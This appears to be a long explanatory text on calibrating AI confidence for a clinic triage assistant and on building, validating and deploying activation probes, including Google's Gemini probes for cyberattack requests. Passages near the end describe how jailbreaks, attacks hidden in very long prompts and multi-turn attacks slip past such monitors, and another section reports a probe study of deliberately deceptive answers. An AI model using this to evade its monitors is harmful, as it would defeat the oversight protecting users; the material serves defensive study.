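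The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, at least near the threshold. If a model gives 0.98 for answers that are right only 82 percent of the time, the operator expects to lose 2 per answer but loses 18 on average, more than three times the price of a review. A low overall ECE doesn't rule this out, since it averages over all levels of confidence.

Checking calibration near the threshold requires labelled cases, and the number needed rises quickly with the stakes. To be fairly sure that the error rate is below 5 percent at a given confidence level, a clinician has to check about 60 labels at that level and find no mistakes. If a missed emergency is assigned a loss of 2,000 rather than 100, the threshold rises to 0.9975, and the clinician has to check about 1,200 labels and find no mistakes.

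An operator who can't collect that many labels can still use the ranking. If the nurses have time to review 50 extra messages a day, they can take the 50 with the lowest confidence. This requires no calibration, but it doesn't show whether 50 is enough.

### Figures for recent models

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. In one condition the model had only the documents that contained the answer, and in the other it had to find them in a full folder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 used the 0-to-100 confidence scale very differently.

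| Model and documents | Answers at 90 or above | Their average confidence | Share of them right | Errors found by checking all answers below 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, relevant only | 123 of 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% | 0 of 21 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, full folder | 118 of 123 | 98.4 | 81.4% | 4 of 26 |
| Fable 5, relevant only | 97 of 123 | 94.5 | 94.8% | 8 of 13 |
| Fable 5, full folder | 81 of 118 | 93.5 | 88.9% | 14 of 23 |

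When the models were given only the relevant documents, checking every Fable 5 answer with confidence below 90 would mean reading 26 answers and would catch 8 of its 13 errors. The same policy would catch none of GPT-5.6-sol's 21 errors, because all of its answers had confidence above 90. A higher threshold, such as 98, might work better for GPT-5.6-sol, but someone would first have to test it on labelled cases.

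The scoring makes both models look somewhat worse than they are, because the automatic grader rejected some right answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Across all six models, 72 percent of the wrong answers in the full-folder condition had a confidence of 80 or more, and Sánchez found that a provisional rescoring lowers this to about 50 percent. Confident errors are common under either scoring, but the exact gap between confidence and accuracy is uncertain.

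*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 slightly older models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some had answers that no model could know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Guessing at random among four options and reporting 25 percent confidence would have scored 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

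ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasize that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. But its Brier score equals that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The poor results further down the list are better evidence that a capable model can have untrustworthy confidence.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to the models in the table, and calibration can change between versions. For models tested on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, Scale Labs publishes accuracy and a calibration error based on stated confidence. This is a useful first check on a new model, but good calibration on exam questions doesn't mean the model will be well calibrated on patient messages.

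### How a model arrives at a stated number

A model might work out its stated confidence when asked for it, by looking back at the question and the answer. Or it might assess the answer as soon as it finishes writing it, store the result, and read it out later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions.

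The prompt contained, in order, a question, the model's answer, a line break, a request for a confidence rating, and a colon, after which the model wrote the rating. Activations reflect only the text so far, so those at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows. If they already determine the rating, the model must have assessed its answer without being asked.

Several interventions showed that the model's confidence rating depends at least partly on its activations at the line break. Adding a "high confidence" direction to these activations raised the later rating, with the largest effect at layers 21 to 25. The same intervention at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, so the information appears at the line break first. Copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed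 the same.

The researchers then blocked the final colon from drawing on the question and the answer. About 10 percent of the ratings changed, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant position. With a shorter prompt, blocking the colon from drawing on the line break changed about 21 percent of the ratings. The model was mostly using an assessment it had already stored, but these effects were partial, so it may also have produced ratings in other ways.

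The stored assessment contains more than the token probabilities do. The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10 percent of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and the activations at the line break explained 38 percent. More information didn't make the ratings better at finding errors. They had an AUROC of 0.71, while the average token probability reached 0.75. (As Kumaran and colleagues note, probes have also separated true statements from false ones better than output probabilities could.)

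In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) investigated why models' confidence numbers run high, using two small models with 3 billion parameters each, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. They took questions that the model had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced the wrong answer with the right one, and traced which parts of the network changed the model's preference for high numbers over low ones.

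Zhao and colleagues found a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that contribute to the model's preference for high confidence numbers. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6 percent of the total, reduced that preference by 74 to 79 percent. Largely the same components appeared on different sets of questions, and they responded more to the presence of an answer than to whether it was right. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these components add a high default to whatever information the model has about its own accuracy.

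Weakening ten of these components lowered the Llama model's ECE on one dataset from 0.570 to 0.020, close to the ideal of 0, but the Brier score was still 0.161. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 20 percent, and was right 20 percent of the time, would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.160. The two measures therefore can't show whether the model's confidence now separates right answers from wrong ones or is just uniformly low.

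The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant is a likely source of the high default. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after that training, using token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but raised the ECE by 0.131. Putting the questions into the usual chat format added another 0.027. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the training and chat format together raised the ECE from 0.040 to 0.137.

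They also found that models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when it appeared as something the user had written. The average difference was 16 points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with a verbal scale. An operator can use this effect without extra training by pasting the assistant's label into a new user message and asking how likely it is to be correct.

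The benefit may be smaller in practice than in the experiment. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence in all four options of every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. On such a set, anything that lowers confidence in every option improves calibration. Most labels from a working assistant are right, so the same change could make the model underconfident in practice.

### An audit of models that return only probabilities

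Some new models return probabilities instead of a written answer. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first of a family of "System 1" decision models. The operator supplies a text and a question with a fixed list of options, and the model returns a probability for each option in a single pass through the network. Companies offer such models for fast sorting jobs, including triage.

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited five open-weight models of this type: Together AI's Tev1 (0.8 and 4 billion parameters), Bespoke Labs' Nimble (9 billion), and Cloudflare's Clef-Flash (9 billion) and Clef (27 billion). He compared them with Google's Gemma4-8B, an ordinary language model, whose confidence he obtained both from token probabilities and by having the model state it as a number.

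The main tests used three sets of 300 cases. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. HANS is a similar task, but its sentence pairs share many words even when one doesn't follow from the other, which misleads models that rely on word overlap. The third set contains emergency triage notes that a program assembled from templates, with equal numbers of immediate, urgent and non-urgent cases. A third of the notes include an alarming but irrelevant sentence, such as one about a worried family.

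#### What the "confidence" field contains

Besides the probabilities, these models return a field called "confidence". For one triage note, Tev1-0.8B gave "immediate" a probability of 0.896, "urgent" 0.061 and "non-urgent" 0.043, and the confidence field contained 0.632. It would be natural to read this as a 63 percent chance of being right. Delaunay showed that in the four smaller models the field is the result of a fixed formula,

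confidence = 1 − H(p) / ln K, where H(p) = −Σ p ln p

Here K is the number of options, and H is the *entropy*, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and ln K when all options are equally likely. In the example, H is 0.098 + 0.171 + 0.135 = 0.404. Dividing by ln 3 (1.099) gives 0.368, and subtracting this from 1 gives 0.632. For all 600 answers he checked, the formula matched to the limits of computer arithmetic.

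The confidence field therefore measures how concentrated the probabilities are and does not take into account whether past answers were right. Clef-27B uses a different formula, which would give 0.844 for the same three probabilities. An operator who applied the 0.95 threshold to the entropy version with three options would in effect require a top probability of about 0.99 and send many more cases to review than intended. The top probability is the better number to use. It also ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as the confidence field in nearly all tests, and clearly better for Tev1-0.8B on HANS (AUROC 0.68 against 0.59).

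#### Calibration results

Each cell below gives accuracy, then the ECE of the top probability. The results for Clef-27B and for Gemma4-8B's stated numbers come from 150 cases per set instead of 300.

| Model | e-SNLI | HANS | Triage notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 86.3%, 0.037 | 66.3%, 0.213 | 63.7%, 0.151 |
| Tev1-4B | 93.3%, 0.029 | 93.3%, 0.030 | 98.0%, 0.108 |
| Nimble-9B | 93.7%, 0.024 | 89.3%, 0.087 | 99.7%, 0.090 |
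| Clef-Flash-9B | 88.3%, 0.069 | 92.3%, 0.075 | 97.3%, 0.098 |
| Clef-27B | 92.7%, 0.049 | 94.0%, 0.032 | 100%, 0.091 |
| Gemma4-8B, token probabilities | 68.7%, 0.286 | 81.0%, 0.144 | 99.7%, 0.003 |
| Gemma4-8B, stated numbers | 85.3%, 0.045 | 54.0%, 0.378 | 100%, 0.136 |

A model that is well calibrated on one kind of text may be overconfident on another. Tev1-0.8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 on e-SNLI, but on HANS its average confidence stayed at 0.88 while its accuracy fell to 66 percent. An operator who had tested calibration only on e-SNLI could not have detected this drop from the model's confidence.

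The larger decision models were instead underconfident on the triage notes. Clef-27B was right every time, but its average top probability was only 0.91, so a threshold of 0.95 would have sent many correct labels to a nurse unnecessarily. Temperature scaling fixed most of this. For Tev1-4B, for example, it lowered the ECE on triage notes from 0.108 to 0.015. It couldn't help where a model's confidence was poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones. When Tev1-0.8B answered a yes-or-no question about whether a patient needed immediate care, the AUROC for this ranking was 0.54, barely better than guessing.

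Gemma4-8B's token probabilities were far better calibrated than its stated numerical confidence on HANS and the triage notes, but far worse on e-SNLI.

A model can rank attacks well and still miss most of them if the threshold is badly placed. In a separate test, half of the 250 prompts were attempts to override a system's instructions or extract its secrets. Tev1-0.8B ranked attacks above harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93, but at the default threshold of 0.5 it caught only 12 of the 125 attacks. Clef-27B caught 119. A lower threshold would have let the smaller model catch more attacks, but with some false alarms.

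#### Questions that affect each other

Operators can save time by putting several questions about a text into one request. Delaunay asked models a three-way question and a yes-or-no question, both separately and together, and compared the answers. With Tev1-0.8B, bundling the questions changed 11.7 percent of the yes-or-no answers across the 900 cases, and on e-SNLI it lowered their accuracy from 92.0 to 82.7 percent. Tev1-4B changed almost none. Size alone didn't prevent changes in the other models, since bundling changed 15.2 percent of Nimble's three-way answers and 16.9 percent of Clef-27B's yes-or-no answers.

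The order of the questions explains much of the effect, because the first question can influence the second but not the reverse. In a subset of 450 cases, Tev1-0.8B changed 22.4 percent of its yes-or-no answers when the yes-or-no question came second and 0.9 percent when it came first. An unrelated companion question, about whether the text was in English, also changed only 0.9 percent of the answers, so the extra length did not cause the effect.

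The two main figures for Tev1-0.8B are hard to reconcile. The model changed 105 answers in one run (11.7 percent of 900) and 101 in the other (22.4 percent of 450). If the 450 cases are half of the 900, the other half contains only about four changes, which suggests that the two runs differed in some other way. The exact rate is therefore doubtful, but the effect of order also appeared in Nimble and Clef-Flash. A clinic that uses such a model should ask about urgency in a separate request, or at least put that question first.

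#### Attribution and limits

These models are fast enough to make attribution practical. The faster ones process 512 altered versions of a text in 1.3 to 3.2 seconds. Delaunay planted rules such as "answer 'immediate' if the note contains either of these two code words" and checked which attribution methods found the words. When both words were present, they filled 71 percent of the top two places in the ranking under leave-one-out, 89 percent under LIME and 100 percent under an approximation of Shapley values. On the triage notes, where the causes were less artificial, only about half of the top-ranked words came from the sentences that determined the right label, compared with a third for a random ranking.

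The triage results are weak evidence of how the models would perform with real patients. The notes follow templates, which probably explains why most models were nearly perfect. A third of the cases were immediate emergencies, but emergencies are rare in a patient portal, so the operator would have to reset the threshold and recheck the calibration there.

### What a confidence score leaves open

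Suppose the assistant labels a message "not urgent" with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.55. The patient may have left out the detail that determines urgency, in which case the clinic should ask a follow-up question. The message may mention a drug that came out after the model's training, in which case a drug reference would help. Or experienced clinicians may disagree about the case. The score is the same in all three situations, and a nurse who reviews the message can correct the label without learning which change would prevent the next error.

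Small changes to the input can also change the model's confidence without changing its answer, as Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*.

The most serious gap is errors that don't lower the model's confidence. If the model learned in training that a dangerous combination of drugs is harmless, it may label a message about that combination "not urgent" with 0.99 confidence, and give the same label in ten runs out of ten. A second model from another company offers only partial protection. Sánchez found that his six models tended to fail on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.43 under the original scoring and 0.21 under the revised one. No confidence threshold will send such a mislabeled message to a nurse, so clinicians also need to check a random sample of the assistant's high-confidence labels.

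## What does a probe show about what the model knows?

A wrong label with 0.99 confidence passes almost any confidence threshold. The model activations that produced it may still differ from those that produce a correct label, and a probe can test for that difference. A probe takes minutes to train, but its score is easy to misread.

### Building a probe

The operator saves one activation per labelled message, usually from the last token at a chosen layer. (A long chart may need activations from many tokens.) A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b, called the bias:

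score = w · h + b

A score above 0 means "urgent".

The simplest way to find the weights is to subtract one group's average activation from the other's. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and urgent notes averaged (3, 1) while the others averaged (1, 1). The weights are the difference, (2, 0). The threshold is the score at the point halfway between the averages, (2, 1), which is 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4. This is the same as a bias of −4. A new note at (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies it as urgent. The second number has no effect because both groups have the same average on it.

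Logistic regression instead searches for the weights and bias that minimize

(1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−y(w · h + b))) + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

where y is +1 for urgent notes and −1 for the rest. The first term is large when notes fall far on the wrong side of the threshold. The second keeps the weights small, which matters when each activation has thousands of numbers and the operator has only a few hundred notes. The function 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) then turns a score into a probability.

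Finally, the operator tests the probe on notes not used to fit it. A probe can need only a modest number of labels. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used differences of means to predict from a trivia question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. The probes worked reasonably well with 160 questions, and did as well with 2,560 as with 48,540.

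### A probe that learns length

Now suppose the second number represents the note's length, and every urgent note in the training data is long. Urgent notes average (3, 5) and the others average (1, 1). The weights become (2, 4), and the halfway point (2, 3) puts the threshold at 16.

| Note | Activation | Weighted sum | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, urgent | (3, 5) | 26 | Urgent |
| Short, not urgent | (1, 1) | 6 | Not urgent |
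| Short, urgent | (3, 1) | 10 | Not urgent |
| Long, not urgent | (1, 5) | 22 | Urgent |

If the held-out notes come from the same files, they will all resemble the first two rows, and the probe will get every one right. In use, it will miss "crushing chest pain, please call" and flag a long letter about a repeat prescription.

A good score on held-out notes shows that a linear rule can recover the label from the activations on similar data. The rule may rely on note length or some other correlate of urgency. The score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. In the small adding network, for example, the copy of k had no effect on the output.

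### Control labels

If a probe is flexible enough to learn almost any labels, its score reflects the probe's capacity more than the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's tag.

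A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, while a small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The network could memorize most of the random tags, so its extra tenth of a point on the real ones is not evidence about ELMo. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, a 2020 critique, objected that the random control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is to memorize each word's tag.

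Newer controls test whether a probe relies on a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well by recognizing position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

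The clinic could do the same with length by shuffling the urgency labels among notes of similar length and training a second probe on the shuffled labels. The second probe can still learn that long notes tend to be urgent, but nothing else about urgency. If the original probe scores no higher than the second, it has probably learned length too.

### Text baselines and new sources

Shuffling all the labels is a much weaker check. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe that sorts texts into ten emotions reaches 63.6 percent accuracy. Trained on shuffled labels, it reaches 10.6 percent, about the same as guessing. But a classifier that only counts words, giving less weight to common ones, reaches 54.6 percent without using the model. The activations therefore add about nine points over word counts.

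On some tasks, a probe can add little to what a word-count classifier already detects. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), such a classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic language and attempts to get around a model's safety rules. An operator who sees a probe score 0.95 on such a task has good reason to try the word-count classifier before relying on the probe, since it needs only text and so also works with a rented model.

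Other probes find more than vocabulary. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests whether a probe can identify, from a model's activations, what kind of capability a request calls for, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading words. The probe was right on 79 percent of them, compared with about 62 percent for the stronger text classifiers.

A result like that still needs testing on text from another source. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests clearly beat a word baseline on prompts meant to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. For the triage assistant, a similar test would use notes from a clinic that supplied no training data, preferably one where patients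 with emergencies write short messages.

### Testing whether the model uses the information

None of these checks involves the model's output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from BERT's activations and checked whether the model could still predict words. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, deleted the direction it had found, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

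| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could detect where phrases start, but BERT predicted words just as well after Elazar and colleagues removed that information. They removed it only at the last layer in this experiment, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random dimensions, which is good evidence that the last step of word prediction depends on part of speech. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker, because removing them meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and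 deleting that many at random also ruins word prediction.

Later work found that the removal method was imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) retested it on three properties, and for two of them random removal did more damage than targeted removal. Two newer methods did not have this problem. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures a trade-off that all such methods face between removing all of the property and leaving everything else intact.

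A probe can also combine information the model uses with information the model ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively and studied a probe that distinguished true statements from false ones. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 16,384 features. They ranked these features once by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in each. Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. That is more than chance would produce (less than one), but the probe and the model still depended mostly on different features.

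Tiwari and colleagues then removed features and counted how many answers changed on statements they had not used to rank the features. Removing 28 features that appeared on both lists changed 12.2 percent of the answers. Removing 28 that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5 percent, and removing random features changed 1.0 percent. The paper's headline figures, up to 27 percent against 6, are much further apart, but they come from the same statements used to rank the features.

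Another way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to swap activations between cases, as Kumaran and colleagues did with stated confidence. Swapping activations between high- and low-confidence questions disturbed the rating more than the control, a swap between two questions with the same confidence. The larger effect therefore did not come merely from inserting another question's content.

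### Probes for correct answers

A probe trained to predict whether the model answered correctly is another source of confidence scores. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared such probes with stated confidence in five open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B, and Qwen3 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The questions came from nine datasets, three each for factual recall, logic and mathematics.

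The sample size is 1,800 questions per domain in the main text but 1,800 per dataset in the appendix. Kale used 60 percent of the questions for training and 40 percent for testing. For a set of 1,800, that means 1,080 training questions, a tenth of which were held back to choose the layer. The table shows averages across the five models for confidence measured after the answer.

| Domain | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
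|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Logic | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

These averages combine several runs. In Kale's direct comparison on the same test questions, calibration error fell by 0.17 for facts, 0.18 for logic and 0.06 for mathematics. When confidence was measured before the answer, the error for mathematics fell by only 0.01.

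Kale chose the layer with the lowest calibration error on the held-back questions, so the choice could not inflate the test scores. With only 108 such questions, Kale may sometimes have picked the wrong layer, which would make the probes look slightly worse than they are.

The comparison also favors the probes because they were trained on about 1,000 graded answers, while the stated confidence was not adjusted using any. Temperature scaling on the same answers might have closed much of the calibration gap, but not the AUROC gap, because it doesn't change how the answers are ranked. The probes' better ranking is therefore stronger evidence than their better calibration that the activations contain information missing from the stated confidence.

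Kale did not include a text baseline, which matters because a probe may only be recognizing hard questions. Kazei (2026) built a question set to test this in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. Many sets mix well-known facts with events from after the model's training, so a probe can do well by detecting a recent year. Kazei added obscure older facts, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat the best text baseline by 2.4 points overall and lost to it by 2.5 points on the obscure questions, but both differences were within the noise. On two other question sets, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the baseline by 21 to 25 points. A correctness probe evidently adds more for some models than for others.

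A probe's advantage over P(True) also depends on the kind of error. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple probe with P(True) in Qwen2-7B. On three sets of ordinary questions, the two were about equally good, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97 for the probe and 0.93 to 0.95 for P(True). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, P(True) fell to 0.48, while the probe reached 0.93. The model is confident in these errors, so a threshold on its own confidence lets them through. Answer length does not explain the result, since a probe that used only length scored 0.54.

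However, Cho and colleagues had the models read right and wrong answers from the dataset, and have not tested the probes on answers the models wrote themselves. The direction they found has a limited effect on what a model writes. Pushing Qwen2-7B's activations along it lowered the error rate from 56 to 52 percent, and pushing them the other way raised it to 61 percent. Pushing them in random directions changed it by less than one percentage point.

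### Correctness probes on new tasks

Kale's gains disappear when the domain changes. With 500 training questions, probes that read the activations before the answer had an average ECE of 0.23 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.31 on another dataset from the same domain. In a different domain, their average ECE was 0.60, much worse than the roughly 0.35 for stated confidence. Kale kept the share of right answers between 35 and 65 percent, so a probe that always reported 50 percent would have had an ECE of at most 0.15. Kale did not test the best probes, which read the activations after the answer, across domains.

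A badly calibrated probe may still rank answers well. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions for six models and tested them on other question sets. Their text baseline was a classifier that used only an embedding of the question. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text baseline | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
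| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text baseline beat the probe for five of the six models. On cities and simple sums, the probe did better for every model, so it had learned something more general than which trivia questions are hard. On word problems, it was close to guessing. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual and arithmetical correctness differently, but the good results on simple sums are evidence against that. The difficulty may instead be problems with several steps, since these probes were given only the question and none of the working.

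That can't be the whole explanation, because probes that read the finished answer also often fail on other kinds of question. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained such probes on seven datasets with three models. The probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, but those for biology and mathematics mostly worked only on their own kind of question. Training on six datasets together did not produce a good probe for the seventh.

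Cho and colleagues got a better result from the same remedy. In five instruction-tuned models, probes trained only on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on other datasets, and training on several datasets raised the range to 0.73 to 0.91. None of those datasets was mathematical, and the answers were again supplied to the models. Azizian and colleagues graded answers the models had produced, which is closer to how a deployed assistant is used.

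A probe may transfer well from one task to another but poorly in the reverse direction. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe trained on a sentence-comparison task reaches an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia, but one trained on trivia reaches only 0.587 on sentence comparison. An operator therefore has to test a probe on the task where it will be used.

A stricter threshold can reduce the number of wrong answers a probe accepts on unfamiliar tasks, but it can also make the probe reject most of the right ones. Azizian and colleagues wanted their probes to accept at most 30 percent of wrong answers on a task absent from the training data. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34 percent on average, and at least 69 percent in the worst fifth of the tests. The most cautious method lowered the average to 9 percent but rejected 76 percent of the right answers. At that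 rate, nurses in a clinic would have to reread about three of every four correct labels.

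## Can a probe be relied on with live traffic?

The correctness probes failed on new tasks because the questions differed from their training data. Even on familiar requests, most of a probe's alarms can be wrong if what it detects is rare.

### Rare events

Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A detector with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate catches 95 of the 100, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.9 percent, are correct. If a person needs two minutes to read each flagged request, reading them all takes about 336 hours, of which about 333 are spent on harmless requests.

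Better recall hardly helps, because even if a detector caught all 100 harmful requests at the same false positive rate, only 1 percent of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, the original detector could flag only 95 harmless requests, about one in 10,500. To be fairly sure that a detector meets this standard, the operator would have to run it on about 32,000 harmless requests and get no false alarms.

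### The Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt. Checking every prompt with a second language model instead might double the cost of running the service. A probe adds almost nothing to that cost because Gemini computes the activations anyway.

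The task is hard because defenders of computer systems write about the same things as attackers. One harmless test prompt is a question about how attackers exploited a software vulnerability in the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested harmless security questions separately from ordinary traffic. They also kept several kinds of prompt out of the training data.

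| Kind of prompt | Training | Choosing the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, ordinary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short, harmless security question | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless security conversation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long, ordinary | No | No | Yes |
| Short attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompt containing an attack | No | No | Yes |
| Attack with a known jailbreak | No | No | Yes |
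| Attack disguised by another model | No | No | Yes |

(A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that helps it get past a model's safety training.)

Even the ordinary short prompts differed between the stages. The training prompts came from one Google product and the rest from another. The prompts for choosing the threshold included no coding requests, while the test prompts were all coding requests. This is a much harder test than holding back a random fifth of one dataset, and closer to real use.

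### Attacks inside long inputs

The simplest probe in the study scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose harmful tokens score 8, harmless ones score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. A prompt with ten harmful and ten harmless tokens averages 3.5, so the probe flags it. If the same ten harmful tokens appear among 990 harmless ones, the average is (80 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.91, and the probe misses them. The long ordinary prompts in the study averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them program code, and at that length ten harmful tokens would barely change the average.

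The probe could use the highest single token score instead, but then one odd token can cause a false alarm, which is more likely in a long prompt. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the probe would flag 0.1 percent of harmless 1,000-token prompts and 59 percent of harmless 900,000-token prompts. One probe that used its highest-scoring tokens caught all of the long attacks but also flagged 44 percent of the long ordinary prompts.

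As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that averages the scores within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. Ten harmful tokens in a row still average 8, wherever they appear in the prompt. A stray token that scores 5 among nine ordinary ones averages (5 − 9) / 10 = −0.4, so it doesn't trigger an alarm.

The average within each window is a weighted one:

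window score = Σ α(j) v(j) / Σ α(j), summed over the ten tokens j in the window

Here v(j) is the score of token j, and α(j) is a weight that sets how much the token counts. The probe computes both from the token's activation, using a small neural network and learned weights. By default it uses ten separate sets of these learned weights. An *attention probe* uses the same kind of weighting, but over the whole prompt at once.

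The table compares four of the probes with three Gemini models that received a prompt asking them to classify each request.

| Detector | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 8.63% |
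| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe, highest window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 55.41% | 27.41% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 2.04% |

The percentages for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts. If that is the size, the averaged linear probe missed 229 and the selected probe missed seven. The attention probe missed 203, so learned weights alone don't solve the problem. The linear probe with a running average missed only four, but it also flagged 75 percent of the harmless security conversations, which is too many for practical use. The Flash-Lite result shows that long inputs are difficult for language models too.

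The selected probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns. This may be partly because the training data contained only 41 such attacks among 3,175 prompts. The window may also contribute, because the first messages in these conversations look innocent and the purpose becomes clear only later, so there may be no short passage that is alarming by itself. The activations carry information from earlier turns, but the probe must have learned to detect the relevant patterns in them.

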